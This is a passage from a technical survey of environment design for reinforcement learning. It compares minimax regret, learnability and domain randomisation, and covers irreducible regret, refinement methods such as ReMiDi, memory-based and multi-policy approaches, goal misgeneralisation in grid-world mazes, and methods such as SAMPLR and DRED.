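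*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the best achievable return more directly. In an avoid problem, the agent only has to stay out of unsafe states, so the method trains a classifier to predict whether any policy can do so for each $\theta$. This classifier could replace the solvability check that Rutherford and colleagues needed. But if it wrongly labels a difficult environment as impossible, it would hide the failures that a designer wants to find. The paper also notes that ACCEL's scores require every episode to run to its maximum length, which leaves fewer policy updates for the same amount of simulation.

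### Should learnability replace regret?

The case for replacing regret is that an agent should train where it can improve now, and that a success rate is easier to measure than the best achievable return. Rutherford and colleagues present learnability as a training signal of this kind and don't claim a worst-case guarantee for it. No such guarantee is possible, because learnability can be 0 on every maze while maximum regret is 1. This happens when a policy always solves half of the solvable mazes and never solves the other half, and the score then provides no signal for improving the policy.

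Practice on mazes of medium difficulty may usually keep an agent from getting stuck in this way, because it makes harder mazes solvable now and then. This is plausible when difficulty increases gradually, but less so when one new skill, such as using a key, separates the easy mazes from the hard ones. A solvable maze can also look impossible by chance, since an agent that solves it 5% of the time has a 60% probability of failing ten attempts in a row. MNA's rule for never-solved environments has the same weakness, so regret-based training with MNA loses the guarantee too.

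Measuring the success rate takes many extra episodes. In the maze experiments of Rutherford and colleagues, SFL used about 50 million simulation steps to choose environments for every 6.6 million training steps. Choosing them took only 2.2 of the 37.9 seconds in each round because the simulator ran up to 25,000 mazes in parallel on a graphics processor. With a slow simulator, the same procedure could take most of the computing time. MNA needs far fewer episodes because it uses every step of each one.

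The formula $p(1-p)$ also requires every episode to end in success or failure, and Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic environments. Monette and colleagues extended it to continuous returns. Since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, they begin with the spread of returns in each environment. Spread alone was a poor guide, because in several domains the returns also varied widely where the agent did very badly. They therefore give less weight to environments with unusually high or low returns:

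$$\mathrm{score}(\theta) = \sigma_\theta \cdot \mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta \mid \mu, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are the mean and standard deviation of returns in environment $\theta$, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $\mu_\theta$ across the stored environments, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density. An environment whose mean return is $2\sigma$ from $\mu$ needs a $\sigma_\theta$ about 7.4 times as large to get the same score as one whose mean return is $\mu$.

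In Craftax, SFL with this score beat replay with MaxMC, the strongest earlier method of environment design in that game. The score still assumes a deterministic environment. It could also favour environments simply because their rewards cover a wider range, though Monette and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments.

Mitsides and colleagues handle continuous rewards in Craftax by adding a pass-or-fail goal to every environment that their language model writes. The game rewards many small achievements, such as collecting wood, so an agent can earn a lot of reward while ignoring the goal. Its success rate would be close to 0, and the program would wrongly treat the environment as too hard. To prevent this, they end the episode when the agent reaches the goal and give a bonus of at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game.

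## What to do when no single policy is best everywhere

Selecting environments by regret can leave an agent training where it has nothing left to learn, even if the regret is measured exactly. This happens when environments look alike but require different actions. The regret that no single policy can remove across such a group is called irreducible regret.

### Two mazes that look the same

Beukman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two T-shaped mazes. The agent reaches a junction and has to turn left or right, but it cannot see the goal, which is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other. The correct choice earns +1 and the wrong one −1. A policy that turns left with probability $q$ has regret $2(1-q)$ in the first maze and $2q$ in the second. The larger of these regrets is smallest at $q = 1/2$, where both equal 1.

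If the family also includes ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, an agent's regret in those mazes is at most 0.9, even if it never reaches a goal. Once the agent flips a coin in the T-mazes, the adversary does best by choosing each T-maze half the time and ignoring the ordinary mazes. The game is then in equilibrium, and the agent satisfies the minimax regret objective whether or not it can solve an ordinary maze. The earlier theorem about success wherever success is possible does not apply here, because it requires one policy that succeeds everywhere.

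Learning stops earlier when the irreducible regret is larger. If the T-mazes paid +0.1 and −0.1 instead, the adversary would keep choosing ordinary mazes until the agent's regret on them fell to 0.1.

Learnability has the same weakness here, because a policy that flips a coin gives both T-mazes the highest possible score. An entropy term like NCC's keeps some training on ordinary mazes, but with NCC's maze setting of $\kappa = 0.032$, a maze with a regret of 0.9 gets only about 4% of the weight of a T-maze, and one with a regret of 0.6 gets about four millionths. Domain randomisation avoids the problem because it keeps the share of ordinary mazes in training fixed.

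Comparing the agent only with policies that have the same limited view does not help either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures regret against the best policy available under partial observability. But a policy that always turns left earns +1 in the first T-maze without seeing the goal, so the coin-flipping agent's regret there is still 1.0.

### Refining the regret game

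Beukman and colleagues keep minimax regret and add a rule for choosing among the policies that achieve it. They call the result Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. The procedure is:

1. Solve the ordinary regret game, and record the policy and the environments that the adversary chooses.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour after every history of observations and actions that it could produce in those environments.
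3. Solve the regret game again on the remaining environments, changing the policy only after other histories.
4. Add the adversary's new choices to the recorded environments, and repeat until none remain.

If $\Theta'$ is the set of recorded environments and $\mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta')$ the set of histories that policy $\pi$ can produce in them, the new policy has the form

$$\pi'(a \mid \tau) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid \tau) & \text{if } \tau \in \mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta'), \\ \bar\pi(a \mid \tau) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

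where the agent is free to choose $\bar\pi$. In the maze family, the first round settles on a coin flip at the T-junction. Ordinary mazes look different, so the second round can train on them without affecting the coin flip.

The guarantees follow from this form. The new policy acts as before in the recorded environments, so its regret there stays the same. In the remaining environments, the agent could keep its old behaviour, so the maximum regret over them cannot rise. Every round therefore preserves minimax regret over the whole family. The final policy also agrees with a perfect Bayesian policy after every history it can produce. Its actions are therefore best for some beliefs about the environment, updated by Bayes' rule wherever that rule applies.

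In the table of four policies, suppose the robot can recognise θ3 at once but cannot tell θ1 from θ2. The equilibrium mixture of A and C has a regret of about 6.3 in θ3. Refinement keeps that mixture in θ1 and θ2 but switches to B in θ3, which lowers the regret there to 0 and leaves the maximum regret at 23.1. Like the best-effort rule for worst-case return, refinement chooses between policies that are equal under the original objective.

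The method doesn't always break ties in the best way. Suppose the agent can also stay put in the T-mazes for a return of 0. Staying put has a regret of 1.0 in both, the same as flipping a coin. Now add a third maze that looks identical at the start, where staying put earns 0.9 and turning either way earns 0. If the first round settles on the coin flip, later rounds cannot change it, and the regret in the third maze stays at 0.9. A policy that stays put would have no regret there and the same maximum regret across all three mazes. A stricter rule would compare policies by their regret in the second-worst environment whenever they tie in the worst one, and Beukman and colleagues name this as future work.

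Applying minimax regret afresh at every point in the episode is simpler, but it can discard useful evidence. In a counterexample by Beukman and colleagues, an agent sees a signal that is right 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which of two environments it is in. Following the signal gives an expected gain of $98 in both environments, so the regret is $2. If the agent recalculates after seeing the signal, both environments are still possible, and minimax regret does not take into account how likely each one is. The minimax-regret choice is then to bet by coin flip, which has a regret of $100. Refinement avoids this because it never revises behaviour that an earlier round has settled.

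### ReMiDi and its tests

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, turns this procedure into a training algorithm. It runs robust replay with one buffer for a fixed number of steps, then starts another buffer, on the assumption that each stage has roughly reached equilibrium by its end. In mazes, it uses four buffers, and each of the first three gets 1,000 replay rounds.

Before adding an environment to a new buffer, the program replays the agent's actions in the environments from earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the whole history matches one from an earlier environment, the program rejects the new environment. If only the beginning matches, it accepts the environment but updates the policy only on the part of the episode that differs. The comparison is exact because the test environments are deterministic. With random transitions, the designer could include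 the random seed in θ or train a model to estimate how likely a history is.

In the theory, old behaviour stays fixed, but ReMiDi trains a single network throughout, so an update on an ordinary maze can change what the agent does in a T-maze. Periodically training on the old buffers might prevent this, but Beukman and colleagues left it out for simplicity, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

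The first experiment used six one-step environments, each with two actions. When every environment had its own observation, ordinary regret training reached zero regret in all six. The environments were then grouped into three pairs, with the same observation for both environments in a pair. In one pair, the right action earned 1 and the wrong one −1, and the two environments needed opposite actions, so the lowest possible maximum regret was 1.0. In each of the other pairs, the rewards were 0.1 or −0.1 in one environment and 0.7 or −0.7 in the other. The lowest possible maximum regret in these pairs was 0.175, which a policy achieves by choosing the action that suits the high-stakes environment with probability 0.875. Ordinary regret training reached the minimum only in the first pair, while ReMiDi reached it in all three.

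In the first maze test, half of the randomly generated environments were T-mazes and half were ordinary mazes with 25 walls. Both replay and ReMiDi used exact regret. Replay trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on unseen ordinary mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of them. In a second test, half the mazes had a "blindfold" that replaced every observation with zeros. Replay trained almost entirely on blindfolded mazes and still solved many ordinary test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi. Training on environments with irreducible regret can therefore still help, because an agent that learns to navigate blindfolded also learns something about mazes in general.

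The lever game is a clearer case. The agent pulls one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. When the agent can see the answer, it earns 1 for the right lever and −1 for a wrong one. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10, so guessing at random has a regret of $20 \times 63/64$, or about 19.7. With a visible answer, regret is at most 2. Agents trained with either method solved about 1 in 64 of the hidden problems, which is the best possible. The ReMiDi agent also solved all the visible ones, but the replay agent failed on them because it had almost never practised reading the answer.

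The last test used four simulated robots. In some environments, the robot had to walk forward while a disturbance scaled its actions. In others, it had to guess an unseen correct action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. Average returns when walking without a disturbance, over ten runs, were:

| Training method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay for regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
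| Replay for worst-case return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues deliberately built these tests around irreducible regret, so the tests show that stagnation can ruin an agent's performance but not how often it occurs. They acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, where one policy can often do well in every environment and rough regret estimates happen to reduce the problem. They expect stagnation to matter more as the estimates improve and environments become more complex.

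### Policies that identify their environment

Regret that seems irreducible may arise only because the policy has no memory. Suppose a controller must keep a drifting cart near position 0. The position follows $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t \pm u_t$, where $u_t$ is the controller's push and the sign is fixed but unknown. A memoryless rule $u_t = -k x_t$ multiplies the position by $1.2 - k$ or $1.2 + k$ at each step, and no $k$ makes both factors smaller than 1 in absolute value. A controller with memory can push once, observe which way the push moves the cart, and then push in the right direction. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives collections of linear systems where no memoryless linear controller can stabilise every system, but a linear controller acting on a short window of past measurements can.

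In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) use memory to explain why domain randomisation can work without any training on the real robot. They bound its shortfall by finding algorithms that learn efficiently in an unknown environment. A learning algorithm is itself a policy with memory, since it chooses each action based on what has happened so far. The best policy with memory must therefore do at least as well as any such algorithm on average over the training distribution. This guarantee applies only to the average, so an average shortfall of 0.01 across 100 equally likely environments could still mean a shortfall of 1 in one of them.

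An agent may need memory even when it can see the entire state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) argues that a limited set of training environments leaves the agent uncertain about how a new one works, and that this uncertainty acts like a hidden part of the state. The problem is then partially observed, even though every training environment was fully observed.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent guesses the label of a picture. Suppose it must keep guessing until it is right, and the training data leave three possible labels for a new picture, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that always guesses the most likely label never finishes in half of such cases. An agent with memory can try the labels from most to least likely, which takes 1.7 guesses on average. An agent without memory can guess at random, which takes about 2.9 guesses on average with the best choice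 of probabilities. But on the training pictures, the best policy names the correct label at once and needs neither memory nor randomness. Giving the network a memory is therefore not enough if training never makes the agent uncertain.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* proposes LEEP, which trains several policies on different subsets of the training environments and combines them so that the agent keeps some probability on each action that one of them favours. This improved performance on unseen levels of Procgen, a set of randomly generated video games. Because LEEP relies on randomness rather than memory, it helps an agent avoid getting stuck, but the agent does not try the options systematically.

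Meta-reinforcement learning trains the memory directly. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RL² as the earliest and simplest memory-based method. RL² gives a recurrent network its past observations, actions and rewards, and keeps the network's memory from one episode to the next in the same environment. In a T-maze that stays the same, the agent has to guess on its first attempt but can turn the correct way every time afterwards, so its average regret over $n$ attempts is $1/n$. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes scoring the total return over all attempts from allowing some unscored exploration before the scored attempt. With one unscored attempt, the regret in the T-mazes disappears.

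Evidence usually builds up more gradually. Suppose the robot at the crate and the ramp has a grip of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, and its grip equals its chance of climbing successfully. One successful climb raises the probability of the high grip to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) gives a planning algorithm that updates the probability of each environment in this way whenever the agent takes an action whose outcome probabilities differ between environments. When an environment's probability is close to zero, the algorithm drops that environment and solves the smaller problem.

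Giving a policy memory doesn't settle which objective to use, because a good average can still hide poor behaviour in one environment, as *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) points out. If the robot's prior gives the low grip a probability of only 1%, the best average policy may skip a test for it because the test would lower the expected reward. Guarantees that hold in every environment don't need a prior, but they are hard to compute. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) approximates the best such guarantee for a class of long-run goals, but its procedure can need computer memory doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

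Learned memory avoids exact planning but has other limits. According to the survey, what recurrent agents learn is highly specific to their training environments, and they struggle to generalise between tasks. Meta-reinforcement learning also needs a lot of simulated experience. *METTA* (2026) uses one memory within each episode and short summaries across episodes. It reports a success rate of over 50% on held-out tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, which is useful progress but far from a guarantee for each task.

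### Preparing several policies in advance

Sometimes the designer does not know the environment, but the operator will. A rescue team may prepare for several possible layouts of a disaster area and learn which roads are blocked just before it sets off. Preparing a separate plan for every layout may be impractical, because people have to approve each plan and practise it. Lutz and colleagues therefore look for the best set of $k$ policies:

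$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\; \max_\theta\; \min_{i}\; \mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi_i).$$

The inner minimum is there because the operator picks the most suitable policy once the environment is known. In the T-mazes, two policies are enough for zero regret.

In the table of four policies, C is the best single deterministic policy, with a maximum regret of 25. The best pair is A and D, with a maximum regret of 8, which comes from using D in θ3. Adding B as a third policy lowers the maximum regret to 0. The best pair therefore leaves out C and includes D, which is not the best single policy by any score. This shows that adding a specialist to the best single policy can be worse than choosing the whole set together.

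Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for $k = 1$ by a reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where a clause might be "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". They turn each clause into an environment where the agent visits the variables in order and chooses true or false for each. The episode ends with a reward of 1 as soon as a choice satisfies the clause, and with no reward if none does. Each environment is easy on its own, since one suitable choice earns the reward. But a single policy makes the same choices in every environment, so it has zero regret everywhere only if its choices satisfy the whole formula. A fast method for finding the best policy would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

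The proof doesn't discount rewards, although the problem does. Increasing the reward at later variables to cancel the discount fixes this. Memory wouldn't make these environments easier, because in every one of them, all the agent has seen while the episode continues is that none of its choices has worked yet.

The algorithm, KAPS, adds an outer search to the branch-and-bound search for a single policy described earlier. The outer search assigns environments to $k$ groups one at a time, and the inner search finds the best shared policy for each group. Brute force is impractical because twelve disaster layouts can form two groups in 2,047 ways, and each group has $8^{32}$ possible policies, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Adding an environment to a group can never lower the smallest maximum regret for that group, so if two environments have no good policy in common, KAPS can rule out every grouping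 that puts them together. It therefore assigns the environments with the worst conflicts first.

Across six kinds of problem, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most. In power management, the maximum regret fell from 5.92 to 0. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with seven possible layouts of holes, it fell from 1.00 to 0. One of those layouts has holes on both squares next to the goal, so no policy can succeed there and it adds no regret. For a maintenance problem with two policies, KAPS proved its answers optimal within about 100 seconds for up to 501 states or 100 environments.

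Two policies may help less in other families. These comparisons used families of 5 to 18 environments, many of which could share a policy. In the hidden lever game, each of the 64 environments needs a different action. If the policies are deterministic, the maximum regret stays at 20 until the designer has prepared 64 of them, one for each environment.

A designer who knows how often each environment occurs can choose a set of policies that covers most environments instead of all of them. *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (2025) looks for a set such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over tasks, at least one policy in it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return. With the probabilities in the table of four policies, A alone is optimal in 80% of environments, and A and D together cover 95%. Covering the last 5% requires either a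 third policy or a tolerance of 8 points. Partial coverage makes small sets practical for varied tasks, but it guarantees nothing about the return in the environments left out.

### What each approach assumes at deployment

The approaches need different information once training is over:

| Approach | What the agent or operator needs to know | Regret in the T-mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Refined minimax regret | Nothing beyond the agent's observations | 1.0 |
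| Memory across attempts | That the environment stays the same | 1.0 on the first attempt, then 0 |
| Two prepared policies | Which policy suits the environment, before starting | 0 |

Refinement needs its extra knowledge during training, to work out which histories each environment can produce. It also works well with memory. An agent that can infer more from its history can tell more environments apart, and refinement keeps the remaining conflicts from stopping progress elsewhere. Memory helps only if evidence arrives while it is still useful and the agent can recover from its mistakes. It doesn't help a robot that discovers a slippery floor only by falling down the stairs. The agent's beliefs can also be wrong if the training distribution misrepresents facts the agent cannot observe.

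Prepared policies depend on the operator identifying the environment correctly. If the operator confuses θ1 and θ2 with probability $e$, using A and D gives an expected regret of $60e$ in either environment. The pair has a lower maximum expected regret than always using C if $e$ is below about 42%. A designer who cannot tolerate a regret of 60 even once may still prefer C. The identification doesn't have to be exact, though, because mistaking θ3 for θ1 means using A instead of D, which adds only 2 points of regret.

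## What happens when some environments are rare in training

A policy can fail in an environment it could easily have mastered, even when there is no irreducible regret, because that environment was too rare in training to affect what the policy learned. Jiang (2023) notes in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that random sampling from a large family can leave useful environments this rare.

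### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

Suppose a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then earn nearly the same reward. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does well until the cheese is somewhere else. Better navigation would not help, because the mouse would still go to the corner. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The policy stays competent in new environments but acts as if it had a proxy goal, which matched the true goal in most training environments.

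*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* classifies environments by whether they can expose a proxy goal. If every policy that is best for the proxy in an environment is also best for the true goal, training in that environment never discourages the proxy. In a separating environment, some policy that is best for the proxy earns well below the highest possible return on the true goal. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner cannot expose a mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese, but most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are separating.

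### How much failure each objective permits

The paper's two main theorems compare average return with minimax regret when training stops slightly short of the optimum. Returns run from 0 to 1, and the policy can observe which environment it is in. Let $f$ be the share of separating environments in training, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far the policy may be from the optimum.

If $f \le \varepsilon$, some policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere counts as nearly optimal for average return. Its return is optimal in non-separating environments and at most 1 below optimal in each separating one, so its average return is at most $f$ below the best. With $f$ = 0.5% and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, a policy can get a return of 0 in every separating environment and still be within 0.005 of the best average. If all environments after deployment are separating, its average return falls to 0.

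A policy within 0.01 of the optimum for minimax regret cannot fail like this. Because the policy can observe the environment, one policy could be optimal in every environment, so the smallest possible maximum regret is 0. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most 0.01 in every environment, and so is its average regret under any reweighting of the family. Conversely, a policy that stays within 0.01 of the best average under every reweighting has maximum regret of at most 0.01.

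Average return gives a much weaker guarantee for rare environments. If the average regret is $\varepsilon$, the average regret in separating environments is at most $\varepsilon/f$. In this example that bound is 2, which is too high to limit regret at all. To guarantee a regret of 0.01 there, training would have to come within 0.00005 of the best average return.

Perfect training would lead to the same policies under either objective, as long as every environment had some probability, because a policy that is best in every environment has both the highest average return and no regret. The result for average return also shows only that a corner-seeking policy can be nearly optimal, not that training will produce one. Whether it does depends partly on which rule is easier for the network to learn.

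Averaging is defensible if separating environments still make up 0.5% of the total after deployment, because the corner-seeking policy then loses at most 0.005 per episode on average. The theorems matter to a designer who expects the frequencies to change. If that designer knows which environments are separating, domain randomisation can draw them more often. Minimax regret is more useful when nobody has noticed the proxy goal, because an adversary can find environments with high regret without knowing what causes it.

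### Conditions for the guarantee

If the policy cannot observe its environment, irreducible regret weakens the guarantee. The policy's average return after deployment is then within $\varepsilon + g$ of the best possible, where $g$ is the smallest possible maximum regret over the family minus the smallest possible average regret on the deployment distribution. In the family of T-mazes and ordinary mazes, the smallest maximum regret is 1.0. If the agent later meets only ordinary mazes and one policy could be best in all of them, $g$ is 1.0. Success in an ordinary maze earns 0.9, so the guarantee is vacuous. The refinement of Beukman and colleagues is one way to address this.

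The rewards must also be correct in rare environments, which designers may not have checked closely. If a rare environment rewards the wrong behaviour, an agent that behaves as intended has high regret there, and the adversary will keep selecting that environment until the agent changes its behaviour. The family must also contain separating environments. If the simulator can only build mazes with the cheese in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret, so the adversary cannot find a maze that exposes it.

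An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only gradually. If it finds environments whose regret is within 0.05 of the maximum, the limit in the example rises from 0.01 to 0.06.

Worst-case return has no such guarantee, because a single unsolvable maze gives every policy the same worst-case return, including the corner-seeking mouse's. In the cheese-in-the-corner experiments, for most training distributions, about 80% of the environments in the worst-case adversary's buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the usual random mazes. Agents trained with this adversary did badly even in the usual mazes.

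### Three tests in grid worlds

The paper tests these predictions in three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid. The agent sees the whole grid, so it can observe the environment as the theorems require.

| Task | Usual environments | Separating environments | Proxy goal | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
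| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake | About 10% |

The experiments varied the share of separating environments in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested every agent on separating environments alone. When the share was below those in the last column, agents trained with domain randomisation did poorly on the true goal but well on the proxy. They still did well in the usual environments, so they had not simply failed to learn the task.

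Replay and ACCEL, the methods that store high-regret environments, needed fewer separating environments. In the corner task, every version of both methods generalised correctly at a 1% share, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust method and did well in all three tasks at every share above zero.

Selection can increase how often an agent trains on a rare environment. A run of 200 million training steps draws roughly 1.6 million new mazes, so if 0.001% of mazes are separating, the run draws about 16 of them. Domain randomisation trains on each of these briefly and then discards it. ACCEL can store one, replay it and fill the buffer with edited copies. The edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese, so they could copy separating environments but not create them. When edits could create them, ACCEL generalised correctly even if the original training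 distribution contained none.

Regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomisation because they also ran episodes to score environments. Extra training does not explain the difference in robustness, though. In the dish task, domain randomisation was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The exact thresholds are specific to these tasks. The agent's observation in the dish task encoded the dish six times and the cheese only once, which made the proxy easier to learn. When it encoded each once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. In earlier work by Langosco and colleagues on CoinRun, a video game, a share of 2% was enough to prevent the problem. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that selection amplifies rare environments than that any particular percentage is safe.

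In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL did well with exact regret, but computing it meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each environment. The practical estimate, like MaxMC, relied on the highest return the agent had ever achieved in an environment. Agents seldom achieve a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate was too low in the separating environments. With this estimate, ACCEL selected those environments no more often than random sampling would, and its agents did worse than those trained with domain randomisation. Editing probably made the error worse by filling the buffer with copies of environments that the estimate wrongly favoured.

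### When rare cases should stay rare

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of black ice to show that selecting environments can do harm. A driver who cannot see the ice needs to know how common it is. If a training method selects icy roads because they are difficult, the car may learn to drive slowly in all weather. The mouse does not have this problem because it can see the cheese, so it does not need to know how often the cheese is in the corner.

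After a history $\tau$ of observations and actions, the best action depends on the probability of each environment,

$$P(\theta \mid \tau) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(\tau \mid \theta).$$

Selection replaces the real frequencies $P(\theta)$ with different ones. This does no harm if the history identifies $\theta$ and training includes every environment that can occur. If the history leaves $\theta$ uncertain, the agent learns to act on the wrong probabilities.

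Jiang and colleagues tested this in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent cannot tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time. A correct apple gives a reward of 3, and a correct banana gives 10. The average reward is therefore 2.1 for always eating the apple and 3.0 for always eating the banana.

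Minimax regret gives a different answer even with perfect training. Always eating the banana has a regret of 3 when the apple is correct, and always eating the apple has a regret of 10 when the banana is correct. Eating the apple in 3 episodes out of 13 and the banana in the rest gives the smallest maximum regret, about 2.3. At the real frequencies, this mixture earns about 2.8, slightly less than always eating the banana. Accepting that loss might make sense if the designer distrusts the 70% figure, but not if they know it is correct.

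In training, the loss was much larger. Replay kept changing which fruit was usually correct, so the agent never settled on one and did worse than domain randomisation, whose average return levelled off at about 1.0. When the correct fruit was instead drawn at its real frequency and replay chose only the layout of the rooms, agents learned to eat the banana and solved levels with more rooms. Ordinary replay did less harm when the apple was correct 50% or 30% of the time. The apple becomes the better choice when it is correct 10/13 of the time, or about 77%, so at these frequencies selection has to distort the odds much more to reach that point.

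### Practising on ice with realistic odds

Drawing hidden facts at their real frequencies works less well for black ice. The agent needs practice on ice to learn how to handle a skid, and realistic sampling seldom provides it. SAMPLR, the method of Jiang and colleagues, lets replay select icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step of a replayed track:

1. The program works out how likely ice is on the rest of the track, given the real frequencies and the ice the car has met so far.
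2. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed, then redraws the ice on the unvisited part of the track using those probabilities.
3. The agent chooses an action, and the policy learns from the reward and next state in the second simulator.

In the experiments, the chance of ice on each piece of track varied between tracks and averaged about 6%. Suppose replay selects a very icy track and half of the first ten pieces have ice. Given the real frequencies, the chance of ice on the next piece is 6/26, or about 23%. The agent practises driving on a road that has been icy so far but learns to expect 23% ice ahead instead of 50%.

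The correction works because a policy with memory can choose its action separately after each history. Selection changes how often each history occurs in training, but the second simulator keeps the probabilities of what follows realistic. A policy that learns the best action after every history in training therefore also acts optimally after those histories when environments occur at their real frequencies.

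The test used Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than the training tracks. Average returns over ten runs were:

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Replay | Replay with realistic ice | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

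When tested at the real frequencies of ice, SAMPLR did as well as replay with realistic ice, and it did better on icier tracks, so the extra practice on ice did not make the car too cautious. Ordinary replay was the worst method in every row, but its agents met less ice than those trained with domain randomisation, so too much ice was not the cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its agents met less ice because dry tracks allow higher returns and therefore larger regrets. Selection can thus make a hidden danger look more or less common than it is, and the designer may not be able to predict which.

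SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to any exact state and the real frequencies of the facts the agent cannot observe. Its reliance on known frequencies is a departure from pure minimax regret, and a designer with no data on ice cannot apply the correction. The experiments used a perfect copy of the simulator and exact probabilities, so a learned model would probably do worse.

### Working from a limited sample

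Designers often have a sample of real environments, such as a set of floor plans, but don't know the distribution it came from. Training only on the sample can lead the agent to memorise it. Generating extra environments reduces this, but the new environments may lack patterns that the agent needs. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) studies this trade-off.

One experiment measured memorisation in Procgen, a set of video games, using 200 training levels per game. With uniform sampling, a simple classifier could identify the current level from the network's internal signals 49% of the time. Replay that favoured levels with large value-prediction errors lowered this to 35% and narrowed the gap between training and test scores. The value network can predict returns almost perfectly only if it recognises individual levels, so levels that the agent has started to memorise tend to have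 small errors and are replayed less often.

Choosing levels to make them hard to identify lowered the figure to 19% but produced the worst test scores of all the strategies, so less memorisation is not always better. Replay caused a different problem in the game Miner, where agents did well on the levels that replay selected but worse on the training set as a whole, and adding more training levels did not raise their test scores.

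Garcin and colleagues then built a family of mazes in which the agent had to use a pattern to find the goal. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings and does not know where the goal is, but green moss tends to grow near the goal and orange lava tends to lie far from it. A random generator ignores this pattern, so it can produce mazes where following the moss leads away from the goal.

DRED starts with 512 sample mazes and trains a generative model on them. It creates new mazes by blending the model's descriptions of two sample mazes, and keeps only those that the agent has solved at least once. The agent trains mostly on the original mazes at first and gradually moves to a mixture of original and new ones. On 2,048 unseen mazes from the same family, DRED's returns were 1.2 times those of the next best method. On 448 unusual mazes that followed the pattern but would almost never appear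 in the sample, DRED solved about twice as many as the next best method.

Domain randomisation, robust replay and ACCEL generated mazes without using the sample, so the comparison is partly between methods with different information. A version of ACCEL that started with the 512 mazes in its buffer still drifted away from the pattern. The agent did much better when training used the same edits but also kept drawing heavily on the original mazes early on, and it came second only to the agent trained with DRED's generative model.

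DRED preserves whatever patterns the sample contains, including ones the designer does not want the agent to rely on. Moss near the goal is a useful clue because the agent cannot see the goal from a distance. Cheese in the corner is also a reliable pattern in the sample, but a mouse that can see the cheese should not rely on the corner to find it. A generative model cannot distinguish these cases from the data alone. If 0.1% of real mazes have the cheese elsewhere, there is a 60% chance that the sample of 512 contains none of them. The designer would then have to add such mazes or allow edits that move the cheese.

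## How far trained policies generalise outside the family

When only the frequencies change, the agent still acts in environments that its designer could have generated. A deployed agent may also encounter a maze larger than any its generator can build, or a soft floor when the simulator has only rigid ones. Papers use "out-of-distribution" both for tests on such environments and for those on hand-designed environments that the generator could have produced but almost never would. The theorems about minimax regret and worst-case return cover only environments inside $\Theta$.

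Suppose a designer trains a walking robot on friction values from 0.3 to 1.0, most of them close to 0.8. The designer could then run any of these tests:

- **Rare member:** a floor with a friction of 0.3, which is inside the family but seldom occurs in training.
- **Out of range:** a floor with a friction of 0.2, which the simulator could produce but the designer left out.
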